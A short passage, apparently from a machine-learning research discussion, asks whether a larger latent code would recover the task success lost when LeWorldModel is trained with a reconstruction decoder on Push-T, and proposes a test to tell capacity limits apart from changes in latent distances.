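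In the linear system of Potapov and colleagues, a larger code removed most of the apparent disadvantage of reconstruction. It is not known whether the same holds for LeWorldModel on Push-T, but this would be easy to test. Without a decoder, success fell when the code had fewer than about 184 numbers and hardly improved above that. The standard code has 192, so it has little room for other details that a reconstruction loss may make it encode. If this lack of room caused the drop to 86%, a code of 400 or 500 numbers should bring success with the decoder back up. If a change in latent distances caused the drop, a larger code alone would probably not help.
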